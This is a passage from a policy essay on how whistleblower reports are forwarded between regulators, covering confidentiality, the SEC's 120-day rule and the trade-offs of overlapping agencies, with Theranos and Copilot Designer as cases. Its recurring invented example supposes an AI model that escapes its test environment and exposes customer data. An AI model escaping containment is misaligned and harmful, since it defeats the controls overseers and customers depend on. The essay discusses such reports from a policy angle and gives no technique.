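The Commissioner knows the outcome only of reports the office keeps. Five of the reports it accepted in 2023 were still open at the start of 2025. The office eventually found some evidence of wrongdoing in four of them and none in the fifth. Three of the four then went to two other regulators, and the fourth needed referral to the police and the tax authority. So even the office of last resort forwarded these four cases to other bodies, at least a year after receiving them.

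Germany has better evidence, because its office keeps a forwarded case open and asks the recipient what happened.

| Recipient | Forwarded | Investigation opened | Not opened | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prosecutors | 108 | 48 | 19 | 41 |
| Other authorities | 190 | 67 | 13 | 110 |
| Total | 298 | 115 | 32 | 151 |

The office knew whether recipients had opened an investigation for only half of the reports it forwarded. Recipients had opened one for 115 of those 147 reports, or 78 percent. Depending on what happened to the other half, the share investigated across all forwarded reports could be anywhere from 39 to 89 percent.

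Far fewer cases had led to a known result. Prosecutors had finished 25 investigations without bringing charges, usually for lack of evidence. Of the 25 investigations other authorities had finished, one ended in a penalty and six in some other outcome, a category that includes new conditions on a business. Many investigations were still running, so these numbers will probably rise. They may also miss some successes, since the Externe Meldestelle des Bundes describes inspectors visiting sites and stopping breaches of workplace safety, environmental, fire and food hygiene rules after it forwarded reports, though it does not say how often this happened.

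Low success rates do not show that forwarding failed, because some allegations are wrong and others are true but impossible to prove. Reports that go straight to the right agency can also lead to no action. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 fiscal year and paid awards to 47 people, and critics cited by Beri and Baker say that only 30 to 50 employees sift the tips. Awards are a poor measure of action because they require a large penalty, but these figures show how much a report's outcome depends on the recipient's staffing.

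To judge forwarding fairly, a government would have to compare forwarded reports with similar ones that workers sent directly to the right agency. Neither Ireland nor Germany can do this yet. The German office repeatedly asks recipients for updates, but some do not answer. Tax authorities often cannot answer because of tax secrecy. A duty to report back, like the one South Korea has for corruption reports, would provide most of the missing information.

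## What the reporter risks when a report is passed on

Each transfer gives another agency a chance to act on a report, but it also means more officials read it and the company may face more questions about it. Managers then have more chances to work out who wrote it. The worker bears most of that risk, but under most forwarding rules an official decides whether to forward the report.

### Why removing the name may not help

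Suppose the engineer in the worked case belongs to a safety team of eight. All eight know that the model left its test environment. Four of them saw the records showing that customers' data was exposed, and three attended the meeting where managers decided what to tell investors. Only the engineer did both, so a report that covers all three subjects identifies the engineer even without a name.

Technical evidence can further reduce the number of possible sources. A test log shows when a run took place, and the company knows who was on duty. A regulator that quotes the log in a letter, or asks for one particular file, may unintentionally identify the engineer who made the report. The company may already suspect someone, because AI insiders often raise their concerns with a manager first.

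The confidentiality rule in the European Union's Whistleblower Directive covers the worker's name and any other information from which someone could "directly or indirectly" deduce who the worker is. If the worker belongs to a team of eight, that could be most of the report, and an authority that removed it all might have little left to forward.

### Who may learn the reporter's identity

| | EU directive | Ireland | SEC |
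|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing identity without consent | With authorized staff who receive or follow up on reports; where the law requires it for an investigation or court case | With people needed to receive, transmit or follow up on the report; where the law requires it; to prevent serious public danger | With listed authorities, to protect investors; with defendants in public proceedings |
| Warning the worker first | Required for investigations and court cases, unless it would jeopardize them | Required for investigations, court cases and public dangers, with similar exceptions; not for ordinary transfers | Not required by the statute |
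| Duty on the next recipient | Same confidentiality rule | Same confidentiality rule | Same rule for US authorities; foreign ones give whatever assurances the SEC considers appropriate |

The directive requires an authority to get the worker's explicit consent before revealing their identity to anyone beyond the authorized staff. It does not say whether staff at a second authority count as authorized. If they do, one authority can send another the full report, including the worker's name, without asking the worker. Otherwise, the first authority must get consent or remove the identifying details. The first reading fits better with the duty to forward reports, but it makes the consent rule much weaker than it appears.

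According to the Law Reform Commission's text of Ireland's Protected Disclosures Act, an official may reveal the worker's identity to anyone the official reasonably considers necessary for transmitting or following up on the report. Officials may also reveal it if they reasonably believe this is necessary to prevent a serious risk to state security, public health, public safety or the environment. The directive has no such general exception for emergencies, so a worker might be able to challenge an official who relied on the Irish one.

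In Ireland, a worker can sue over an unlawful leak of their identity, and the person responsible can face up to two years in prison. But an official who took "all reasonable steps" to avoid revealing the worker has not broken the rule. A court might have to decide whether deleting the worker's name was enough when a log in the report still pointed to one engineer out of eight.

Workers elsewhere in the EU need to check their own country's law. In April 2026, Whistleblowing Monitor's *Tracking Implementation of EU Directive 2019/1937* (2026) considered none of the 27 national laws fully compliant with the directive.

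The SEC can share identifying information more freely, but only with certain recipients. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 78u–6*, these are the Attorney General, state regulators, foreign securities authorities and a few others. The SEC must first decide that sharing the information is necessary to carry out the Securities Exchange Act and protect investors.

That list suits reports of fraud better than reports about AI. It includes any "appropriate regulatory authority", a term the SEC defines narrowly. eCFR's *§ 240.21F-4 Other definitions*, part of the online edition of federal regulations, names banking regulators and any others that securities law designates. It does not name the FTC or CAISI. The SEC could probably send either agency a warning that identified nobody, but perhaps not the engineer's test log. It could send the log to the Attorney General if it thought this was necessary to protect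 investors.

### Ireland's check before a transfer

Ireland's Protected Disclosures Commissioner can bypass a prescribed person if sending them the report would risk "serious penalisation" for the worker or the loss of evidence. The commissioner must then choose a recipient who appears able to protect the worker's identity. This power would be useful if, for example, a senior official at the obvious regulator had recently worked for the developer.

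It has gaps, though. A prescribed person that sends a report straight to another prescribed person does not have to make the same check. The Commissioner also tells the worker about a transfer only after making it, even though the worker may be the only person who knows about the official's old job.

By then the worker cannot withdraw the report. This rule is justified because an employer that discovered who wrote the report could otherwise press the worker to withdraw it, or make withdrawal a condition of a settlement. The danger would also remain even if the worker changed their mind. But a worwho can neither veto who receives the report nor withdraw it needs to know its likely route in advance. The OPDC advises workers to use its "pre-engagement procedure" before submitting anything, and that is the time to name any organization that should not see the report.

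The European Commission has described a gentler rule for reports inside corporate groups. If a subsidiary finds that only another company in the group can fix a problem, it should ask for the worker's agreement before passing on the facts. This works because a worker who refuses can withdraw the internal report and go to a public authority instead. But a worker who withdraws a report from a public authority often has only the press left to turn to, so the withdrawal could leave nobody dealing with the danger.

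### What else can change

Legal protection may not carry over when one agency passes a report to another. Under the SEC's rules, a person becomes a whistleblower under the Dodd-Frank Act when they give the SEC information in writing, so the engineer does not gain that status if the FTC forwards the evidence. An engineer fired before writing to the SEC would probably have to rely on other laws, such as Sarbanes-Oxley, and would lose the chance of double back pay under Dodd-Frank.

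Answering a follow-up call carries a similar risk in Britain. The original report to a listed body stays protected after that body passes it on, but if an unlisted second body asks for more details, a tribunal could treat the engineer's answers as a new disclosure that has to pass the stricter test. The engineer could avoid this by answering through the first body.

Exposure to public-records requests also varies by agency. US law exempts from the Freedom of Information Act any information that could identify an SEC whistleblower, and US authorities that receive this information from the SEC must also keep it confidential. The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act contains no equivalent, so a report that began at another agency might have weaker protection. The SEC's *Whistleblower Awards and Protections* (2017) explains that even at the SEC, people who use the online form get additional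 confidentiality only if they answer "yes" when asked whether they are filing under the whistleblower program. People who don't want an award also need to answer "yes" to get it. A report that another agency forwards does not include that answer.

In Ireland, a manager named in a report might request a copy of the file under data protection law to try to find out who wrote the report. The Irish Act restricts the right to a copy where the copy could identify the worker.

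In Ireland, transferring a report does not restart the feedback deadline. The country's *Protected Disclosures Act Statutory guidance for public bodies and prescribed persons* (2023) requires the sender to pass on the date of the first acknowledgement. If an authority acknowledged a report on March 2 and transferred it on April 6, the new recipient would normally have until June 2 to give feedback.

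Anonymous workers can lose contact with investigators altogether when their report is passed on. The AI Office's tool has a two-way inbox. The European Commission's *Minutes of the eighth meeting of the Commission expert group* (2022) describe a presentation on GlobaLeaks, an open-source program that also lets an authority exchange messages with someone whose name it does not know. But the second agency cannot use the first one's inbox. Unless the first agency relays its questions, the second may have to close the case for lack of evidence or question the company without the worker's answers.

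Hiring a lawyer can solve this problem, though it costs money. The SEC's confidentiality rule, as published by FindLaw, requires anyone who submits information anonymously to have a lawyer and to give the SEC the lawyer's contact details. Any agency that later receives the file can then contact the lawyer.

### The SEC's 120-day rule

The order in which people report can decide who receives an award. A worker who first tells another authority can keep that earlier date by giving the SEC the same information within 120 days. In an invented example:

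- **March 2, 2027:** The engineer sends evidence of false statements to investors to the FTC.
- **April 15:** A colleague sends the same evidence to the SEC.
- **May 10:** The FTC forwards the engineer's file to the SEC.
- **June 30:** The 120 days end.

If the engineer files with the SEC by June 30, the SEC treats the information as if it had arrived on March 2, ahead of the colleague's. If the engineer files on July 1, the colleague comes first, and the engineer would probably get credit only for information that materially added to what the SEC already knew. The FTC's referral in May does not count as the engineer's own submission. If the colleague had never written, an engineer who filed late could still ask the SEC to recognize them as the original source of the FTC's file, but would have to prove they were.

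The earlier date counts only if the first report went to certain recipients, including Congress, any federal authority, a state attorney general, a state securities regulator and the company's own reporting channel. California's Office of Emergency Services and the EU's AI Office do not qualify.

A referral from one of these unlisted offices could even make the engineer ineligible for the award. Suppose the engineer reported only to the Office of Emergency Services, which passed the report to the FTC. If FTC investigators questioned the engineer before the engineer wrote to the SEC, the later submission would not count as voluntary, and the SEC pays only for voluntary submissions. It would still count as voluntary if the engineer had gone to California's Attorney General first, because the rule makes an exception for people who had already volunteered the same information to a listed authority.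 The simplest precaution is to file with the SEC on the same day as the first report.

### Trade secrets, dangerous details and classified files

Trade secrets are the easiest of the three to transfer. Under the EU directive, a worker may lawfully disclose them if the report meets the directive's conditions, and authorities may use or disclose them only as far as "proper follow-up" requires. That should cover sending them to the competent authority, but probably not sending them to five authorities in case one is interested.

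This rule limits the purposes for which an agency can use a secret, but it doesn't reduce the damage if the file is stolen. An agency needs secure computers to hold details of how to defeat a model's safeguards, or of a weakness that could let someone steal the model. None of the forwarding rules above sets a specific security standard for such material, although the directive requires confidential channels and secure transfers. The safest arrangement would be for one qualified agency to keep the sensitive file and let officials from other agencies read it there.

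Irish law has special rules for a disclosure that "might reasonably be expected to facilitate the commission of an offence", which could include a working method for making a model carry out cyberattacks. An engineer can still report the method with protection to a prescribed person who covers the subject. If there is no such person, the Act generally protects only disclosures to the employer or a legal adviser. On that wording, an engineer who sent the method to the Commissioner because no regulator covered model safety might lose protection. A careful engineer would describe what the method achieves and leave out the steps.

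Classified information has the tightest limits on sharing. The directive does not change national rules on it, so an authority with a duty to forward a report still cannot send a classified file to an office that cannot lawfully hold it. In the United States, officials generally need both a security clearance and a work-related reason to see such a file, and being on the SEC's sharing list gives them neither. An agency without cleared staff can receive an unclassified account of the problem and the name of a cleared official to contact.

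Ireland keeps such material out of its ordinary reporting channels. A disclosure that might harm the state's security, defence or international relations is not protected if the worker sends it to a prescribed person. The worker can instead tell the employer, a legal adviser or, on stricter conditions, a special office called the Disclosures Recipient. Some public-sector workers can also tell a minister. The rule depends on the harm the information might do, so it can cover a document with no official marking. An engineer who reports that a model can attack power grids could make such a disclosure without realizing it.

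### Should the worker have to consent?

The best argument for asking the worker before every transfer is that they know things the official does not, such as who else saw the log and which regulator's staff are friendly with the company. The worker also bears the consequences of a mistake. People who expect to keep some control over their report may be more willing to make one, although the evidence for this is thin.

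Letting reporters veto a transfer can harm other people. A frightened worker may refuse a transfer that would have stopped a dangerous release, and an anonymous one may never see the request for consent. Secrecy can also protect institutions. The EESC, an EU advisory committee, records in its *Evaluation of the Whistle-blower Protection Directive* that many of those it consulted feared overly strict confidentiality rules could undermine public scrutiny.

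The case against a veto is much stronger in an emergency. If a model is about to go on sale and could seriously hurt people, the worker's job should not outweigh those people's safety. The usual objection is that officials will stretch the word "emergency", which would be easy with AI because almost any capable model might cause a disaster one day. California's 24-hour reporting rule for companies offers a narrower test, an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

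Even in an emergency, the receiving agency usually needs the facts about the danger more urgently than the reporter's name. An emergency rule should therefore let an agency pass on the facts without the reporter's consent, but the name only if the receiving agency cannot act without it.

### Splitting the report or sending a summary

Splitting a report by subject, as the Irish Commissioner does, limits what each agency sees. The data protection authority would learn only what four members of the engineer's team knew, and the securities regulator only what three knew. But the company would hear from both agencies, and if their letters arrived in the same week, managers could compare the lists of who knew each part and find the one name on both. To prevent this, the agencies would need to coordinate their questions, or ask for a whole quarter's records instead of one file.

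Sending a summary first avoids some of this. The first agency could tell the second that a named developer's model can leave its test environment, and offer the evidence if the second agency confirms that it has authority over the matter and can keep the file safe. An agency without that authority would not see the log. The U.S. Code already sets a similar condition for some FTC files, which a foreign agency can receive only after showing a genuine legal basis for keeping them confidential.

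But a vague summary is easy to ignore, and an official without technical training may leave out the detail that makes the danger credible. The worker should therefore check the summary before the agency sends it. The EU directive already requires authorities to let workers correct the written record of a report made by phone, so extending that right to summaries would be a small step. The worker could catch technical errors and point out a date or file name that would reveal who made the report. If the worker did not reply within a few days, the agency could send a more general version. In an emergency, it should send the summary at once and let the worker correct it afterwards.

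## Do overlapping agencies catch more, or leave reports to each other?

Sending a report to a second agency adds to the worker's risk, so it is worth doing only if it makes action more likely. Supporters of overlapping powers argue that one agency can act if another fails. Critics expect officials at each agency to assume that another agency is handling it.

Overlap is normal in US government. The average federal law delegates power to almost three executive agencies, according to research cited in *When we walk in the White House, we’re joined at the hip*, and most joint policymaking between agencies is voluntary. Freeman and Rossi (2012), in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, call coordination one of the great challenges of modern governance.

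### The case for duplication

In 1969 Martin Landau of the City University of New York published *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*, which defended duplication in government. It opens with a flight that had rudder trouble but landed safely because the pilot used other features of the aircraft to compensate. Landau credits the reliability of airliners to such redundancy, or spare capacity that can take over when a part fails.

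Duplication also exposes mistakes. Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021) quotes Landau's argument that nobody could detect an error in an organization with only the minimum number of parts. If a single agency receives all reports about AI models and wrongly closes a report, no other office has the information to notice.

Gersen (2011), in *Designing Agencies*, reviews later research and adds two advantages of overlap. An industry has to spend more to win over several regulators than one. Legislators can also make agencies compete by giving more money, staff or authority to the ones that perform well.

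### The case against it

Scott Sagan set out the opposite danger in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, an article from 2004. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at US nuclear facilities. Sagan argued that this could make the facilities less secure, for three reasons:

- Common-mode error: an added part can introduce a fault that disables the whole system. Another engine gives an aircraft another backup, but it is also another engine that can catch fire.
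- Social shirking: people do less because they expect others to do the job.
- Overcompensation: people who feel protected take bigger risks.

Involving more agencies also raises the risk of a leak. Suppose each agency independently has a 5 percent chance of letting a company find out about an investigation too early. With three agencies, the chance of at least one leak is about 14 percent, and one leak could give the company time to destroy evidence that all three need.

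Shirking is a particular risk with technical reports. Psychologists call it "pluralistic ignorance" when people in an unclear situation see that nobody else seems worried and conclude that nothing is wrong. An official who does not understand a failed containment test may be reassured that another agency has not reacted, but that agency's staff may not understand the test either.

*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) tested Sagan's ideas with a computer simulation of a guard force. The force's power is the number of guards multiplied by the effectiveness of each one, so hiring more guards does not help if effectiveness falls faster than numbers rise. Infiltrators among the guards caused common-mode errors that reduced security. Shirking wasted resources and worsened the effect of those errors. Overcompensation did not backfire alone, but it left the system more vulnerable to infiltrators.

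These results depend on the simulation's assumptions, and they are about guards rather than regulators. In *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn also points out that Sagan's arguments show only that the size of a guard force needs careful thought. More guards might still bring a substantial benefit.

*A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting, 2003) uses a mathematical model to examine when duplication is likely to help. A political leader decides how many agencies get the same task, and each agency decides how hard to work. According to Gersen's summary, duplication makes things worse when the agencies share the leader's goals, because they tend to rely on each other's work, but it brings policy closer to what the leader wants when their goals are far from the leader's. For AI, this suggests that overlap would be most useful to a Congress that wanted strict supervision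 from reluctant agencies.

### What three agencies would miss

The benefit of sending a report to several agencies depends heavily on how much they shirk. Suppose three agencies each receive a report, any one of them could correct the danger, and each has a 50 percent chance of acting. If their decisions are independent, the chance that none acts is 12.5 percent (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5), compared with 50 percent for a single agency.

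Now suppose that officials relax because the other agencies exist, and each agency's probability of acting falls to 0.2. The chance that none acts is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51.2 percent, slightly higher than with a single diligent agency. Overlap does net harm only if the probability falls below about 0.21, which means officials would have to become less than half as likely to act.

The agencies may also fail for the same reason. Suppose one report in five is so badly written that no agency would act on it, and each agency independently has a 0.625 probability of acting on any other report. Each agency still acts on half of all reports, but all three miss 24 percent, nearly twice the 12.5 percent they would miss if their failures were unrelated.

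| Arrangement | Chance that the danger remains |
|---|---|
| One agency, which acts half the time | 50% |
| Three independent agencies, each acting half the time | 12.5% |
| Three agencies, with one report in five too unclear for any of them | 24.2% |
| Three agencies that each relax to 0.2 | 51.2% |
| Three independent agencies, each acting half the time, when all three must act | 87.5% |

The last row describes a danger that the three agencies can correct only if they all act. The chance of that is 12.5 percent, so dividing the work makes failure much more likely.

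These probabilities are invented, and even Germany's relatively good records are too incomplete to supply real ones. The calculation also assumes that every agency receives the report. If a worker tells one agency and its staff tell nobody else, the chance of failure stays at 50 percent however many other agencies have the power to act. Overlap therefore reduces the chance of failure only if workers report to several agencies or agencies pass reports on.

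### Three ways to lose a report

A report can fail because no agency has power over its subject, a gap Gersen calls "underlap". The engineer's warning that a model can leave its test environment falls into such a gap in US federal law. But some gaps are less certain than officials claim. The Environmental Protection Agency insisted that it had no power over greenhouse gases until the Supreme Court ruled against it in 2007. An agency that says an AI report is outside its remit may likewise be reading its powers too narrowly.

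A report can also fail when several agencies have the power to act on it but none takes the lead. If a developer makes false claims to customers about its safeguards, the FTC and dozens of state attorneys general might all be able to sue. Shirking is most likely in such cases, because each office has a reason to let another pay for the investigation.

In other cases, each agency has only part of the evidence, as when engineers at one developer each report to a different regulator. Each part might look too minor to pursue, even if together they would show that managers knew about a dangerous model and hid it.

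Adding an agency with the right powers would fix only the first of these problems. It could make shirking worse, and it would not bring the fragments together unless the agencies shared them.

### Theranos

Theranos, a California company, claimed to run a wide range of blood tests on a few drops from a finger prick. Tyler Shultz, an employee, discovered that the company's quality checks used commercially available equipment instead of its own Edison device, according to Michigan Public (2022).

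Longreads' *Theranos Whistleblower Shook the Company and His Family* (2016) recounts that in 2014 Shultz complained anonymously to New York officials who ran a proficiency-testing program that included Theranos. Such programs check a laboratory's accuracy by sending it specimens with known values. Shultz alleged that Theranos doctored research and ignored failed quality checks. He made the same complaint to its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, on April 11 that year, according to KFF Health News' *The Man Who First Blew The Whistle On Theranos* (2016).

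The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) is the main federal regulator of clinical laboratories. It is unclear whether New York investigated Shultz's complaint or forwarded it to CMS. According to Entrepreneur, CMS later received a separate complaint from a former employee, who alleged that managers had told staff to keep using the technology in 2013 and 2014 even though its results varied radically within a day.

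The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, inspected two Theranos sites between August 28 and September 16, 2015. It made 14 observations, including some on device design and complaint handling (Brennan, 2015, *FDA Details Theranos Deficiencies in Two Form 483s*). CMS finished the on-site part of its inspection on November 20 and found that the laboratory failed to meet five of the main federal conditions.

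Fortune (2016) reported that in January 2016 federal officials told Theranos its laboratory practices posed "immediate jeopardy to patient safety". Connecticut Public (2016) reported that in July CMS said it was revoking the certificate of the laboratory in Newark, California, and would fine the company $10,000 a day until it complied. Theranos also voided two years of Edison results. Holmes and the company's former president, Ramesh Balwani, later received prison sentences of about 11 and 13 years for fraud.

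Overlap seems to have helped, because CMS and the FDA could act regardless of what New York did with the first complaint. But the case doesn't show that New York ignored Shultz, or that a referral would have brought CMS in sooner. It's also uncertain whether the later complaint caused the inspection. CMS called it a "recertification and complaint survey" in a letter, so it was partly routine, and the Wall Street Journal had published its investigation of the company by then.

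The partial evidence New York held may never have become part of the federal case. In a statement carried by KQED's *Government Says Theranos Lab Problems Pose Immediate Jeopardy to Patients*, Theranos said that CMS had made no findings on alleged cheating in proficiency tests. CMS may not have had the evidence, or it may have looked and found nothing.

California's own laboratory regulator, Laboratory Field Services, was a poor backup to CMS. It was responsible for more than 22,100 laboratories, but it inspected only about half of those it should have and left some complaints uninvestigated, according to the California State Auditor's *Follow-Up—California Department of Public Health* (2015). The auditor had found similar problems in 2008, and concluded that consumers were in effect relying on CMS.

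The audit attributes this to poor management and does not show that staff did less because CMS existed, although the pattern resembles social shirking. The state and federal systems were also not fully independent, because a section of Laboratory Field Services monitored laboratories and investigated complaints for CMS. Poor management there could have weakened both systems.

The auditor recommended that California abolish its duplicate licensing and rely on CMS. This is reasonable, since the backup barely works, especially as laboratories were paying fees to both governments. Landau's argument implies that repairing the state's licensing would be better, because without it a mistake by CMS would be harder to catch.

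### Shane Jones and Microsoft's image generator

In 2024 Shane Jones, a Microsoft employee, warned that the company's image generator, Copilot Designer, could create violent and sexualized pictures. According to AIWI, he tried internal channels before taking his concerns to the FTC and the US Senate.

The FTC and senators could both take an interest, but neither had clear power over the safety of an image generator. The FTC could act if Microsoft had misled customers about the product. Senators could question the company but not order it to change anything. AIWI does not mention any referral between them.

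Microsoft kept the product on the market and updated some of its safety features, and OpenAI publicly acknowledged the matter. AIWI credits these responses to Jones's decision to escalate his concerns. But he had also made his warnings public, so Microsoft may have been responding to bad publicity rather than pressure from officials. We also can't conclude that the FTC did nothing, since it usually keeps its investigations confidential.

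The case probably involved both a gap in powers and a lack of leadership. Sending the warning to a third body with no power over the product would have added publicity but no authority to order a fix.

### A vehicle-safety report

Lukasz Krupski raised safety concerns at Tesla after helping prevent an accident there. AIWI says his reports to US regulators contributed to a recall of 2 million vehicles and triggered federal investigations into self-driving technology. AIWI does not name the regulators, date the reports or describe any transfer between agencies.

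The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration is clearly responsible for vehicle safety at the federal level and can order a manufacturer to recall defective cars. Unlike Jones's warning, a report about driving software therefore has an obvious destination, even if other agencies are interested in the same company.

A recall of that size would normally be based on crash records and engineering evidence as well as one person's report, so it is impossible to say how much Krupski's information contributed. He won two legal cases and about £10,000 in compensation, but had not found work when AIWI published its account.

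All three cases are also unusually well known. A report that gets lost between two agencies seldom becomes famous, so well-known cases tend to make overlap look more successful than it is.

### Naming a lead agency

When several agencies have power over the same report, Congress could name one to lead. The lead agency would divide the work, chase late replies and tell the worker which agency was responsible for the report. Gersen notes that in some models, agencies are easier to hold to account when it is clear which one is responsible for what.

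When one agency is in charge, officials at the others may stop paying attention. The others should therefore keep their powers and be free to act if the lead agency has not opened an investigation within a fixed period, such as 60 days. In an emergency, they should not have to wait.

*Administrative Law Goes to Wall Street* (Gersen, 2014) calls two arrangements for sharing power under the Dodd-Frank Act "either-or enforcement" and "Mother-May-I." A rule for AI reports would similarly need to settle whether other agencies may act freely or must first ask the lead agency. Requiring permission would avoid duplicate demands on the company, but the lead agency could also refuse, which would stop other agencies from acting as a backup.

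Having a lead agency does not require Congress to abolish overlapping powers. Camacho and Glicksman (2019), in *Differentiating Coordination and Overlap in Banking Regulation*, warn against treating overlap and poor coordination as the same problem. Two agencies can work well together even if they have the same powers, and separating their powers entirely does not ensure that they will share the partial information each holds.

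### A default recipient for unowned subjects

A lead agency cannot help if no agency has the power to act on a report. For those reports, the law could name a default recipient, as Ireland does with its intake office. CAISI would again be the best candidate for the engineer's warning, because it could confirm the danger and tell Congress what power was missing.

Other agencies might label difficult reports "unowned" and send them all to CAISI. To discourage this, the law could require an agency to explain in writing why it lacked the power to act, and let CAISI return the report if the explanation was wrong. Workers should also be protected when they report directly to CAISI as the default recipient. Otherwise, their safest route would still start at an agency that could not help.

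### Joint triage and shared case numbers

In joint triage, staff from several agencies review new reports together and decide who should do what. This is the most direct remedy for scattered evidence. For example, a securities lawyer might see nothing unusual in a developer's statement to investors until a CAISI engineer explained that a test had contradicted it.

Joint triage meetings can also lead several agencies to dismiss the same sound report, if everyone relies on one poor summary or defers to the first confident speaker. Each agency should therefore record its own view before the meeting. Even then, joint triage takes time and lets more people see the report, so it would suit serious or puzzling cases better than routine ones.

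A shared case number is cheaper and reveals less. Agencies would give the same number to every report, referral and company notice about one incident, and a restricted register would show which office had each file and whether it was still open. An official about to close a case could see that two other agencies had already closed theirs and that no one else was working on it.

The records could also connect reports made years apart. In at least 67 percent of the 30 cases that Beri and Baker studied, someone had blown the whistle on the organization before. Where the wrongdoing was ongoing and had a known end date, it typically lasted about three years, long enough for a second agency to catch what the first one missed. But most of these organizations were very large, so the earlier reports may have concerned something else. Somebody would still have to recognize that two reports described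 the same problem before giving them the same number.

### Recording why an agency declined

Agencies should also have to record why they decline a report. The California State Auditor (2010) found that the state's laboratory regulator had closed many complaints without taking action. Without a reason on file, a supervisor cannot tell whether staff found a complaint baseless, thought CMS was handling it or had no time for it.

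A short list of reasons for closing a report would be enough: no legal power, another named agency is acting, too little evidence, or too few staff. An official who says another agency is acting should have to confirm it with that agency first. This would prevent the simplest kind of shirking, in which two offices each close a report because they believe the other is handling it.

Some officials would pick whichever reason caused the least trouble, so an inspector general or auditor should check a sample. The rule would also produce the figures missing from the calculation above, including how often agencies decline a report because they lack the power to act and how often because they are relying on another agency.
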